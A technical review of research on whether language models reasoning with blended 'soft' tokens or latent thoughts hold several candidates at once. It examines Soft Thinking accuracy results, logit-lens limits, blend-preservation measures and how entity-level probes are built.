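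Zhang and colleagues got a much worse result when they fed QwQ-32B the plain average of its five most probable tokens. The model solved only 6.66 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, and its average output was close to the limit of 32,768 tokens. The problems were harder and the blend contained more tokens, so the two results need not conflict. But a model that reduced every blend to its most probable token would not have failed like this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give no accuracy for blends of 10 or 15 tokens. If the model was producing nonsense in those runs, we could learn little from its readings about how it handles alternatives when it is reasoning properly.

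Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also fed Qwen2-1.5B equal blends of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy of the readings fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens the blend contained. In a copy of the model with random weights, it stayed high in every layer. They concluded that pretraining teaches models to commit to one token in the last layers. But entropy also drops with ordinary tokens, because the last layers have to predict the next word. An untrained network hasn't learned to make such predictions, so the entropy of its readings might be just as high after a single token.

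### Does blending improve accuracy?

Zhang and colleagues supported their claim mainly with accuracy figures. Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's average accuracy across four maths and science benchmarks from 83.84 to 86.32 per cent. It shortened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct solutions by 22.4 per cent. Average accuracy improved for all three models tested, on these benchmarks and on coding problems.

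The gain was largest on AIME 2024, where QwQ-32B went from 76.88 to 83.33 per cent, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues reported the best of several settings for Cold Stop, a rule that ends the reasoning once the model has been very confident for a given number of steps, to prevent the repetitive loops that unfamiliar inputs can cause. The improvement on AIME 2024 and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench depended on Cold Stop as well as the blends. Without the rule, Soft Thinking scored 73.33 per cent on AIME 2024 and 56.98 per cent on LiveCodeBench, below the 76.88 and 62.00 per cent for written reasoning.

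Others have not reproduced the gain in accuracy. In the runs by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, QwQ-32B scored about 96.8 per cent on MATH500 with Soft Thinking and Cold Stop, against 97.08 per cent with ordinary tokens. On AIME 2024, it scored about 76 per cent against 77.29. Its outputs were 7 to 12 per cent shorter, which reproduces some of the reduction in length. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on two smaller models and five maths benchmarks, averaging over 32 runs. Soft Thinking without further training scored slightly lower than ordinary tokens on both models, with 56.28 against 58.09 per cent on one and 24.96 against 25.79 per cent on the other.

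Wu and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks, ending the reasoning only when the end-of-thinking token became the most probable. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, greedy | 71.57 | 82.64 | 76.85 |
| Written reasoning, sampled | 78.50 | 82.35 | 82.99 |
| Soft Thinking | 72.13 | 80.06 | 79.21 |
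| Soft Thinking with Dirichlet noise | 78.36 | 81.39 | 83.12 |
| Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise | 79.55 | 83.04 | 83.41 |

Soft Thinking did worse than sampled written reasoning in all three models. Its score was close to greedy decoding's in the DeepSeek model, as the Greedy Pitfall predicts, but less close in the other two.

The last two rows show the remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, which is to randomise the weights at each step. The version with Gumbel noise draws a random number g_i for each token from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and computes new weights from the original probabilities p_i:

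y_i = exp((ln p_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((ln p_j + g_j) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.9 and chose 0.5. Suppose wug has a probability of 0.6 and zug 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. With τ at 0.5, the new weights are 0.31 for wug and 0.69 for zug, so zug now has the larger weight. In general, a token's chance of receiving the largest weight equals its original probability. The Dirichlet version draws the whole set of weights from a distribution centred on the original ones, but Wu and colleagues found it hard to make these weights both random and well mixed.

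Gumbel noise brought Soft Thinking 0.4 to 1.1 points above sampled written reasoning. But if the model follows the leading token, as Wu and colleagues found, randomizing which token leads largely restores ordinary sampling. Most of the recovery could therefore come from the randomness, and only the small remaining margin from the blend. Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the richer information in soft tokens, but still hold that existing models cannot reason along several paths in parallel.

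Researchers have since used Gumbel noise in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the better of several attempts. Plain Soft Thinking always produces the same chain for a given problem, so it gives no different attempts to compare. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses the noise to vary the attempts, and repeats the claim that soft tokens allow parallel exploration. When Koriagin and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average accuracy of single attempts was almost equal, at 61.39 and 61.28 per cent. When a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct, the soft version solved 85.18 per cent of problems and the ordinary version 82.39. This suggests that the soft version's attempts were more varied, which could happen without any single attempt following several paths. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) uses soft tokens during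 training and reports no clear advantage to using them when the trained model solves problems.

### Blends of brackets

Even a perfectly preserved soft token may contain nothing worth exploring. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the most probable tokens in individual readings were often alternative prepositions or punctuation marks rather than key entities in the problem. A blend of "(" and "{", for example, reflects uncertainty about notation, and either choice leads to the same mathematics. They therefore question whether superposition over tokens is desirable, and suggest that useful parallel exploration would have to combine whole reasoning strategies.

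In Zhang and colleagues' example, multiplying 43 by 34 requires both 43 × 4 and 43 × 30, so the model's uncertainty between 4 and 30 is only about which product to compute first. Neither choice leads to a dead end that parallel search would help avoid.

A strategy also usually takes many tokens, and a sequence of soft tokens doesn't record which tokens belong to the same strategy. Suppose one strategy begins "Let x" and another begins "We know". A blend of "Let" and "We" followed by a blend of "x" and "know" could also stand for "Let know". Wu and colleagues observed that the model avoids such mixtures by continuing only from the dominant token. *Superposed Decoding* (2024), an earlier method for writing several drafts of a text at once, also feeds the model a weighted average of token embeddings. But it stores the drafts separately and uses statistics of short word sequences to determine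 which next token suits each draft.

The forks in ProsQA are a better test in this respect, because a wrong turn there can lead to a dead end.

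## Could the logit lens miss a superposition that is there?

When the logit lens shows a single token, the hidden state may hold only one candidate, or it may hold several in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. The tests on soft tokens are evidence against superposition only if researchers can rule out the second possibility.

### A narrower definition

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' definition of superposition required a hidden state to encode a distribution over candidate continuations "in some basis of computation". They replaced this phrase with "in token space" in the revised version.

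A basis is a set of directions that serve as coordinates for a vector. Under the April wording, any basis counted, including ones that nobody has identified. The logit lens uses only one basis, the rows of the output matrix, so no lens reading could have ruled out superposition in this broad sense. Under the revised wording, candidates count only if they raise the scores of tokens, which is what the lens measures. The lens can therefore test for superposition as now defined, but a negative result rules out less, because a model might still hold several candidates along directions that do not correspond to tokens.

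The lens could miss a superposition in the toy vocabulary of wug, zug and blicket. A hidden state might consist of the blicket embedding, half of a vector a and half of a vector c. Later layers treat a as wug and c as zug, but both vectors are orthogonal to all three token embeddings. The lens gives blicket a probability of 0.96. It gives the same reading if the state contains all of a and none of c, so the KL divergence between the two readings is zero. The cosine similarity between the two states is 0.87, because it compares the whole vectors, including the parts the lens doesn't detect.

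The two experiments on soft tokens therefore don't rule out a substantial blend outside token space. The token-swap experiment included cosine similarities, which don't depend on the lens, but most of its blends were almost single tokens. The equal-weight blends were substantial, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe their effect with entropies and KL divergences, both computed from lens readings.

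Hidden states have plenty of room for a superposition that the logit lens would miss. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states in Claude models as sums of up to about 25 of the Jacobian lens's token directions. These sums never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance. For vectors representing individual concepts, the median was 6 to 7 per cent.

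However, the small part that the lens can decode has a disproportionate effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped its representation for that of another item. Swapping only the token-aligned part brought the new item into the model's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, about 93 per cent, did this in only 5 per cent of trials, and in none when the researchers kept the swap from changing the token-aligned part in later layers. Suppressing the token-aligned part left the model fluent but impaired its complex internal reasoning. If parallel search works like other multi-step reasoning, the lens should be able to decode some of it.

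Another of their experiments shows a model using a grammatical category that the lens did not reveal. They gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readings. When they asked for the part of speech instead, related words appeared in the readings at three positions in the same passage. The lens could also miss a candidate that a model uses without having to name it.

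These results come from the Jacobian lens, which the logit lens approximates well only in late layers. Switching to the Jacobian lens would solve only part of the problem, because it still works mainly with single tokens (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Both lenses could therefore miss a blend of two reasoning strategies that have no one-word names.

### High entropy in an untrained model

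In the revised paper, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran their test on Pythia-1B, using equal blends of k randomly chosen tokens. As with Qwen2-1.5B, they computed the entropy of the lens reading at each layer and used randomly initialised weights as a baseline. They also repeated the measurement at successive checkpoints from Pythia-1B's training.

A rough calculation suggests that an untrained model will give high entropy whatever its input. A new output matrix typically consists of independent random numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Pythia-1B's hidden states have 2,048 entries, which normalisation brings to a typical size of 1. Each logit is then a sum of 2,048 small random terms, with a standard deviation of

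s = 0.02 × √2048 ≈ 0.9

Logits that differ so little produce nearly equal probabilities. When logits follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the entropy over a vocabulary of V tokens is approximately ln V − s²/2. With about 50,000 tokens, this gives 10.8 − 0.4 = 10.4 nats, close to the maximum of 10.8. The calculation doesn't depend on what the hidden state contains, so in an untrained Pythia model, which has separate input and output matrices, a blend of 15 tokens and a single token would both give about 10.4 nats.

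Tracking the readings across checkpoints does not solve this problem, because the last layer's entropy should fall during training even for ordinary tokens. A better measure would be the difference in entropy between blends and single tokens at the same checkpoint. If training destroys blends, this difference should shrink relative to the difference between the two inputs' hidden states in an untrained model. Checking this requires a way to measure the hidden states themselves.

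### Measuring a blend without the vocabulary

Backour developed such a measure. He began with a behavioural test, combining the embeddings of three words with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, with weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter. He put the combined vector into a question asking for its colour in one word. If the model's answer reflected the weights, red would have a probability of 50 per cent, and green and blue 25 per cent each. Averaged over six sets of words and ten versions of the question, the prediction was 99.5 per cent red. He then tried 325 different weightings in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. Almost all gave nearly all the probability to one colour, and the predicted colour changed abruptly as the weights varied.

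A hidden state could contain all three colours and still lead to the answer "red". The model had to answer in one word, and "red" is a sensible description of something that is mostly red.

Backour therefore compared the hidden state for a blend with those for its pure components. For a blend of two words, let w be the weight of the first word and h(w) the resulting hidden state at some layer. The pure words give h(1) and h(0). The recovered weight is

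α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The angle brackets denote an inner product. The formula measures how far h(w) lies along the straight line from the second word's state to the first's. If wug gives the state (1, 0), zug gives (0, 1) and a 60/40 blend gives (0.9, 0.1), this layer has increased the weight of wug from 0.6 to 0.9. If the layer preserves every blend exactly, α(w) = w.

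He summarised the errors in a score called CALIB:

CALIB = 1 − (1/Z) · E_w |α(w) − w|

Here E_w is the average over weights, and Z is a constant chosen so that a layer that always jumps to the nearer word scores 0. Exact preservation scores 1. If the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Z is 0.25.

The test set had 1,000 questions about properties such as speed, temperature and size, each with a blend of two words that call for different answers, such as rocket and turtle. For every trained model, Backour also tested five networks with the same architecture but random weights. The scores at the last layer were:

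| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

With evenly spread weights, the scores for Qwen3.5-4B correspond to an average error of 0.167 in the trained model and 0.067 in the untrained ones. Because the output matrix doesn't affect these scores, they are much stronger evidence than entropy that training damages blends. The untrained networks also score well below 1, so the architecture causes some of the distortion.

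Larger models preserve blends less well in both families. Untrained networks show part of this trend too, but the gap between them and trained networks widens from 0.19 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.48 in the two largest. This makes it less likely that scale alone will allow off-the-shelf models to reason with blended inputs.

In the trained Qwen3.5-4B, the score falls gradually, from 0.82 after the first layer to 0.51 a quarter of the way up, 0.46 at the halfway point and 0.33 at the end. This does not fit well with a collapse within the first few layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the score drops to 0.39 at a quarter of the depth and then recovers to 0.54 at the halfway point, which suggests that a low score does not always mean the weights are lost.

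CALIB can understate what a hidden state preserves. If a layer turns weights of 0.6 and 0.7 into 0.90 and 0.97, it scores badly, but a later layer could still tell the two blends apart. The recovered weight also measures only the hidden state's position along the line between the two pure states. If the blend in the earlier example produced (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), where the third number indicates a mixture, α would still be 0.9.

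Backour acknowledges other limits. Blended embeddings may not represent every kind of continuous state a model could reason with. Most of his measurements involve two words at a time, and all come from two model families. The random networks show that learned weights matter, but not which aspect of training is responsible. He measured only preservation, not the performance of a model trained to reason with continuous states.

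### Softmax distorts even a perfect blend

The lens has a further weakness that would remain if a model preserved blends exactly. Let the tokens A and B lead to final hidden states with logits z_A and z_B, and assume that a blend with weight w on A produces exactly the weighted average of those states. The output matrix is linear, so the logits are also averages:

z(w) = w·z_A + (1 − w)·z_B

Softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns the sum into a product:

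exp(z(w)) = exp(z_A)^w · exp(z_B)^(1−w)

The probability of each token y is therefore

q_w(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w · q_B(y)^(1−w)

where q_A and q_B are the predictions after the pure tokens. This is a weighted geometric average, whereas a faithful report of the weights would be the arithmetic average w·q_A + (1 − w)·q_B. The same formula applies to a lens reading at any layer that preserves the blend exactly, apart from a change of scale due to normalisation.

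The difference can be large. Suppose wug leads to blicket with a probability of 0.999 and to gorple with 0.001, and zug leads to the reverse. A perfectly preserved 60/40 blend of wug and zug would then give blicket a probability of about 0.80 instead of 0.60. For a 96/4 blend, which has about the average entropy of QwQ-32B's soft tokens, gorple's probability would be 0.0017 instead of 0.041. The KL divergence from the reading for pure wug would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, similar to what Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found in the middle layers when they swapped a soft token for its most probable token. Their result is therefore compatible with the model fully preserving what little blending there was.

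Geometric averaging also affects the test that Wu and colleagues ran at forks, where they gave the two most likely tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It penalises any continuation that one of the two tokens makes very improbable. The following table compares three possible continuations:

| Continuation | Probability after the top token | Probability after the runner-up | 60/40 geometric average, before rescaling |
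|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the top token | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 0.0015 |
| Unremarkable after both | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| Favoured by the runner-up | 0.000001 | 0.2 | 0.00013 |

Ten ordinary continuations would be enough to push the runner-up token's most likely continuation out of the top ten, while the top token's most likely continuation stayed in. Softmax could therefore cause some of the decline that Wu and colleagues observed, even if the hidden state contained both tokens in the original proportions. Backour computed his scores before any softmax, so the distortion they show in other pretrained models is in the hidden states themselves.

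### What happens over many steps

Softmax distorts only the researcher's reading in the logit lens, but in Soft Thinking it also sets the weights of the next input, so the distortion can build up from step to step. Backour analysed this loop for two candidates, A and B, again assuming that the transformer itself preserves every blend.

Let w_t be A's weight at step t, and define u_t = 2w_t − 1, which is 1 for pure A, 0 for an equal blend and −1 for pure B. Let Δ_A be the log-odds of A against B in the next prediction when the input is pure A, and Δ_B the same log-odds when the input is pure B. Then L = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 measures how much the log-odds depend on which input is given, and b = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2 is their average over the two inputs.

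Averaging the logits gives log-odds of w_t·Δ_A + (1 − w_t)·Δ_B, which equals b + L·u_t. Converting log-odds x into a probability gives 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives tanh(x/2). The next value is therefore

u_{t+1} = tanh((b + L·u_t) / 2)

With no shared preference, b is zero and the equation becomes u_{t+1} = tanh(L·u_t / 2). Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so each step multiplies a small imbalance by about L/2. The imbalance therefore grows if L is above 2 and shrinks if it is below 2. When L is 2, the odds in favour of each candidate's own continuation are e² to 1, or about 88 to 12 per cent.

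Two examples show A's weight on either side of the threshold:

| Step | L = 4, starting from 55/45 | L = 1, starting from 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

In the first example, u goes from 0.1 to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, then settles near 0.96. A slight preference has become a near-certain choice without any new evidence for A. In the second, the blend remains, but its final weights reveal little about the original ones, because a 30/70 blend would end up with almost the same weights. At exactly L = 2, the imbalance still shrinks because tanh(u) is less than u for any positive u, but it does so slowly.

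In a real model, L changes from step to step. Backour proved that if L stays above some value greater than 2 and b is zero, the initial majority survives, and in the long run the blend is at least as lopsided as it would be with L fixed at that lower bound. If L stays between zero and some L_max below 2, the effect of the starting weights is multiplied by at most L_max/2 at every step. A lasting shared preference can keep such a blend unequal, but the long-run imbalance is at most b_max/(2 − L_max), where b_max is the largest size that b reaches.

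To find out which case applies to real models, he followed the two pure branches for 50 steps in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it and averaged their logits by hand. In both models, L was mostly above 2 and b was much smaller. Blends that started slightly to either side of equality soon moved to opposite extremes. Dividing the logits by a temperature lowers L, and in his simulations the blends began to merge instead of separating when L fell to around 2. This switching point is weak evidence for the theory, because he simulated it with the theory's own equation. The values of L measured in the two models are more informative.

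No single temperature can keep all blends intact, because lowering it makes one candidate win faster and raising it erases the weights. Backour also proved that if changes in context can shift the candidates' weights in every possible direction, a correction that adapts to the context needs at least K − 1 separate pieces of information about it to preserve a blend of K candidates. He did not measure whether this condition holds.

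Coconut avoids this particular loop because it feeds back a hidden state without applying softmax. The analysis therefore explains why Soft Thinking tends to follow one path, but it does not predict that Coconut will do the same.

### One hidden state, two readings

Experiments on Huginn-3.5B, another kind of latent reasoner, show how much a negative result can depend on the decoder. To produce each token, the model runs two blocks that process the input, then four blocks (R1 to R4) in a loop, and then two final blocks, the coda, that prepare the output. With 16 rounds of the loop, a hidden state passes through 68 blocks.

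Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested Huginn on arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, with instructions to answer immediately. They decoded each hidden state with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which passes the state through the coda before applying the output matrix. These are some of the most probable tokens they found:

| State after block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
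|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens for R4's output were numbers or minus signs, but someone using only the logit lens might conclude that the output contained nothing about the problem. At R1, the logit lens was more informative than the coda lens. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 may use a different format because its output has to work for both the next round and the coda. They conclude that researchers must check each lens layer by layer.

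Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should represent 6 before 7. They selected 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and tracked the ranks of both numbers, using R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens. Both numbers rose quickly in the first few rounds, with the final answer ahead. For most questions, the intermediate result overtook it at around the sixth round. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they did not test this. They had chosen R3 and R4 because readings from those blocks best matched the final prediction. That choice might favour the final answer, but the other blocks showed no clear sequence either. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but cautioned that it might exist in a form too subtle or distributed for their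 tools to detect.

In a five-week project, von Busch also decoded Huginn's hidden states with the logit lens and a variant adapted to the model's architecture. In some readings, the answer changed from wrong to right over successive rounds.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Huginn and to Ouro-2.6B, which runs a stack of 48 layers four times. A lens fitted to Ouro's final output showed only punctuation during the first three runs. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each run, they found meaningful content from the second run onwards. In a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, for example, "Italy" appeared during the second run, though the word was not in the riddle. The lens for the final output had missed this content because a single linear map could not follow it from one run to the next.

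In Huginn, each lens worked only for hidden states within about two rounds of the one it targeted. When the question asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, Wang and Reid used several lenses to read "Tokyo" from the second or third round through the last. They accept a reading only if the lens ranks a known concept well above chance and changing the hidden state along the concept's direction has the expected effect on the model. Their examples show that an unsuitable lens can miss a concept that a hidden state contains. Each example concerns a single concept, so they do not show that Huginn holds several candidates at once.

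### Which negative findings survive

The best-supported negative finding is that pretrained models distort substantial blends of tokens, often until one token dominates. Wu and colleagues found this at forks in QwQ-32B's reasoning. Backour found it without a lens, in the hidden states of other models answering simple questions. The results support each other but don't cover exactly the same case, and neither shows whether a weak trace of the other token survives.

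The evidence that ordinary soft tokens collapse is much weaker, because most of them are almost single tokens to begin with. For the same reason, ordinary soft tokens don't support the claim that Soft Thinking explores several paths.

Backour's method cannot show whether the lens misses a superposition in fine-tuned Coconut, because it requires the hidden states of the pure candidates, and nobody chooses the candidates that go into a latent thought. The lens is also less well justified there than at ordinary positions, because the training loss does not directly require latent thoughts to decode into the right tokens. A lens reading that favours one entity is evidence about the part of the thought that the output matrix can decode, but another part could still carry the alternatives. If later steps used that other part, removing the thoughts should harm the model's answers on puzzles that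 require a search.

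## How is an entity-level probe built?

To test whether a latent thought holds both wug and zug, researchers score each name with an entity-level probe. Research groups have built these probes quite differently, and some of the differences can change what a model appears to be doing.

### Scoring a single name

An early version predates Coconut. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model that completes this in two steps must first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name. Yang and colleagues call him the bridge entity. They took the hidden state at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", applied the logit lens with its normalisation step, and recorded the log-probability of the first token of his name:

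score_ℓ = log p^(ℓ)(first token of "Stevie Wonder")

The score means little by itself, because a name that begins with a common token scores higher in almost any context. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with an altered one that no longer described the bridge entity, for example by replacing "Superstition" with "Thriller" or "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of". If the model ignored the description, the original prompt would score higher about half the time. In LLaMA-2 7B, it scored higher in 71 per cent of cases at the best layer when they changed the song or other starting entity, and in 63 per cent when they changed the relation.

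These percentages show how often the score rose, but not by how much. A rise from one in a million to two in a million counts the same as a rise from 1 to 50 per cent. The method also measures one candidate at a time, whereas a test for superposition has to compare several.

### Making the model write the next step

Hao and colleagues' probe scores several candidates by returning the model to text:

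1. Run Coconut on a puzzle for k latent thoughts.
2. Insert the marker that ends latent reasoning, so that the model goes back to writing.
3. Add the word "Every", which begins each written step after the first.
4. For each candidate, multiply the probabilities of the tokens in its name.

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write this score as

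p(name) = Π_i p(token_i | context, "Every", earlier tokens of the name)

If "lempus" were split into the tokens "lem" and "pus", with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.95, its score would be their product, 0.33. In the puzzle about Alex, the first thought replaces the written step "Alex is a …", and the next step starts with "Every" and one of Alex's categories. The candidates are therefore the nodes one arrow from Alex after one thought, and the nodes two arrows away after two thoughts.

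This method works for names that span several tokens because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Aswal and colleagues also leave the scores unnormalised, so all the candidates score low when the model cannot predict which categories come next.

The probe takes its reading at a later position than the latent thought. By the time the model predicts a name, it has processed the end marker and "Every" through all its layers, with access to the whole question. It could therefore get Alex's categories from the question, even if the thought contained none of them. The forced prefix also steers the model towards category names. Without it, some of the probability might go to other continuations, such as the final answer.

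*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* points out that a sensible written continuation is unsurprising, since Coconut trains on mixtures of latent thoughts and text until its final stage. Nonsense would also be hard to interpret, because a model that wrote it after two thoughts might have forgotten the mixed format. Hao and colleagues trained each earlier stage for only five epochs (passes through the training data), then stayed in the final stage, which has no written steps, until epoch 50.

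### Decoding the latent thought directly

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues apply the output matrix to the hidden state at each reasoning position, with no detour through text. They keep only the probabilities of the entities in the puzzle's graph and divide each by their total. Finally, they sort the entities into four groups:

- *Correct next* is the node that the correct chain reaches at this step.
- *Wrong neighbours* are nodes one arrow away that do not lead to the answer.
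- *Target* is the answer.
- *Other* covers the remaining entities in the graph.

Suppose the second latent thought in the Rex puzzle gives these probabilities, with nothing on Rex or dax:

| Token | Group | Raw probability | Share among entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| wug | Correct next | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| zug | Wrong neighbour | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| blicket | Target | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| gorple | Other | 0.01 | 0.1 |
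| Everything else | None | 0.90 | Left out |

The last column suggests a thought divided mainly between the answer and the two possible next steps. But 90 per cent of the probability was on tokens that name no entity at all. If each name is a single token, the share of entity v is

share_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_{u ∈ E} exp(z_u)

where E is the set of entities and z_v is the logit of v. Only the differences between the entities' logits matter. All four raw probabilities could be a thousand times smaller, and the shares would be exactly the same. Normalising makes it easier to compare candidates, but the shares should come with the total probability on entities, so that readers can tell a strong preference from a faint one.

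Names that span several tokens are harder to score here than in Hao and colleagues' method, because a latent thought yields only one distribution. For "lempus", there is no second distribution, conditioned on "lem", that gives the probability of "pus". The simplest solution is to score the first token of each name, as Yang and colleagues did. But ProsQA includes the categories yerpus, yimpus and yumpus, and if the tokenizer split off the "y", all three would receive the same score. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues do not explain how they scored such names in GPT-2.

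The from-scratch models avoid this problem because every node has its own token, but their small vocabulary creates another. If 23 of the 40 symbols are nodes in the current puzzle, a reading that spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary puts 58 per cent on entities. In GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens, an even spread would put less than 0.05 per cent on 23 tokens. The same raw probability on entities can therefore be strong evidence in GPT-2 and no evidence in a from-scratch model.

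### Sorting nodes into groups

The size of a group affects its total. A puzzle with 23 nodes might have one correct next node, one wrong neighbour, one target and 20 others. If a thought held no information about the puzzle, each node would get the same share, and the "other" group would get 87 per cent. If instead the target had a share of 0.2, the correct next node and the wrong neighbour had 0.1 each, and each of the 20 others had 0.03, "other" would still have the largest total, 0.6, even though each of its nodes scored lower than any node outside it. Comparing each group's total with the share it would get by chance would correct for this.

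Some nodes don't fit the groups well. Hao and colleagues report that a ProsQA puzzle has 1.6 shortest routes to the answer on average, so there is often more than one good next node. A node on a second route is neither a wrong neighbour nor the next node in the chosen solution. Nodes two or more arrows ahead are also hard to place, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues exclude anything reachable from the current node from "other". At the last step, the correct next node and the target are the same.

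The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed the written-reasoning model the correct chain as they probed it. They probed Coconut on 300 puzzles and the written-reasoning model on the first 50 of them. The written-reasoning model never had to continue from its own mistakes, whereas Coconut continued from whatever thoughts it had produced. The written-reasoning model could therefore move more easily in order from one correct node to the next.

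### Comparing a thought with node embeddings

Zhu and colleagues skip the softmax. They take the inner product of each latent thought t_i with the embedding u_v of every node:

score_v = ⟨t_i, u_v⟩

Zhu and colleagues also group the nodes differently. *Reachable* nodes lie within i steps of the start, and *not reachable* nodes lie further away or have no path from it. *Frontier* nodes are exactly i steps away, and *optimal* nodes are the frontier nodes that lead to the answer. An optimal node therefore also counts as frontier and reachable. They report the mean score per node so that a group doesn't score higher just because it is larger.

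Means can still hide the difference between a blend and a single candidate. The table compares two possible second thoughts in the Rex puzzle, assuming that the embeddings are orthogonal and have length one. One thought is the equal blend of Rex, dax, wug and zug from Zhu and colleagues' construction, and the other is pure wug:

| Group | Members | Mean score, equal blend | Mean score, pure wug |
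|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | wug | 0.5 | 1 |
| Frontier | wug, zug | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reachable | Rex, dax, wug, zug | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Not reachable | blicket, gorple | 0 | 0 |

Pure wug contains no superposition, yet its mean scores fall from optimal to frontier to reachable to not reachable. Zhu and colleagues observed the same order in their trained models, so the order alone is not evidence of a parallel search. They also plotted histograms of the individual scores, which are more informative. If each thought held a single node, the frontier scores would cluster at two extremes, high for the chosen node and near zero for its rivals. If each thought were an equal blend of nodes, the frontier scores would all lie between those extremes.

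When each node is a single token and the embedding and output matrices are the same, the inner products are the logits from which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compute their shares. The size of these logits affects how blended a thought appears. For the equal blend above, logits of 0.5 and 0 give each of the four nodes in the blend a share of 0.19 and each of the other two a share of 0.12, which looks almost like no preference. If the logits were ten times larger, each node in the blend would have a share of 0.25 and each of the others less than 0.002.

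Even then, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' groups would misrepresent this blend. Wug and zug would have a quarter each, and "other" would have half, because Rex and dax belong to neither the next step nor the answer. Since visited nodes stay in the blend, "other" can grow as the search proceeds, so a large share is ambiguous unless the plot separates visited nodes from irrelevant ones.

### Averages can hide certainty

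An average over many puzzles can be spread across several nodes even when the probability in each puzzle is all on one node. For example, in ten puzzles like Rex's, the second thought might put all its probability on the correct next node in six and all of it on a wrong neighbour in the other four. The average would be 60 per cent for the correct next node and 40 per cent for the wrong neighbour, exactly as it would be if each of the ten thoughts split its probability 60/40.

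Entropy can separate the two cases if researchers compute it before averaging. Write p_i for the distribution in puzzle i and p̄ for the average over N puzzles. Then

H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ_i H(p_i) + (1/N) Σ_i D(p_i ‖ p̄)

The first term is the average spread within a puzzle, and the second measures how much the puzzles differ from one another. H(p̄) is 0.67 nats both when every thought is certain and when every thought is a blend. When every thought is certain, the first term is zero and the whole 0.67 comes from differences between puzzles. Superposition is the other case, in which every thought is a blend and the whole 0.67 comes from the first term.

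Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' main plots combine puzzles that have the same number of steps. This keeps the steps aligned, but the plots show only each group's overall share, so they can't distinguish a mix of thoughts that each favour one candidate from a set of thoughts that each blend several. Hao and colleagues used a better summary for their own probe. For each test puzzle, they added up the scores of the top candidate, the top two and the top three, then plotted how each sum varied across the test set. If every reading put all its weight on one candidate, the three curves would coincide. A gap between the first and second curves means that some readings gave weight to a second candidate.

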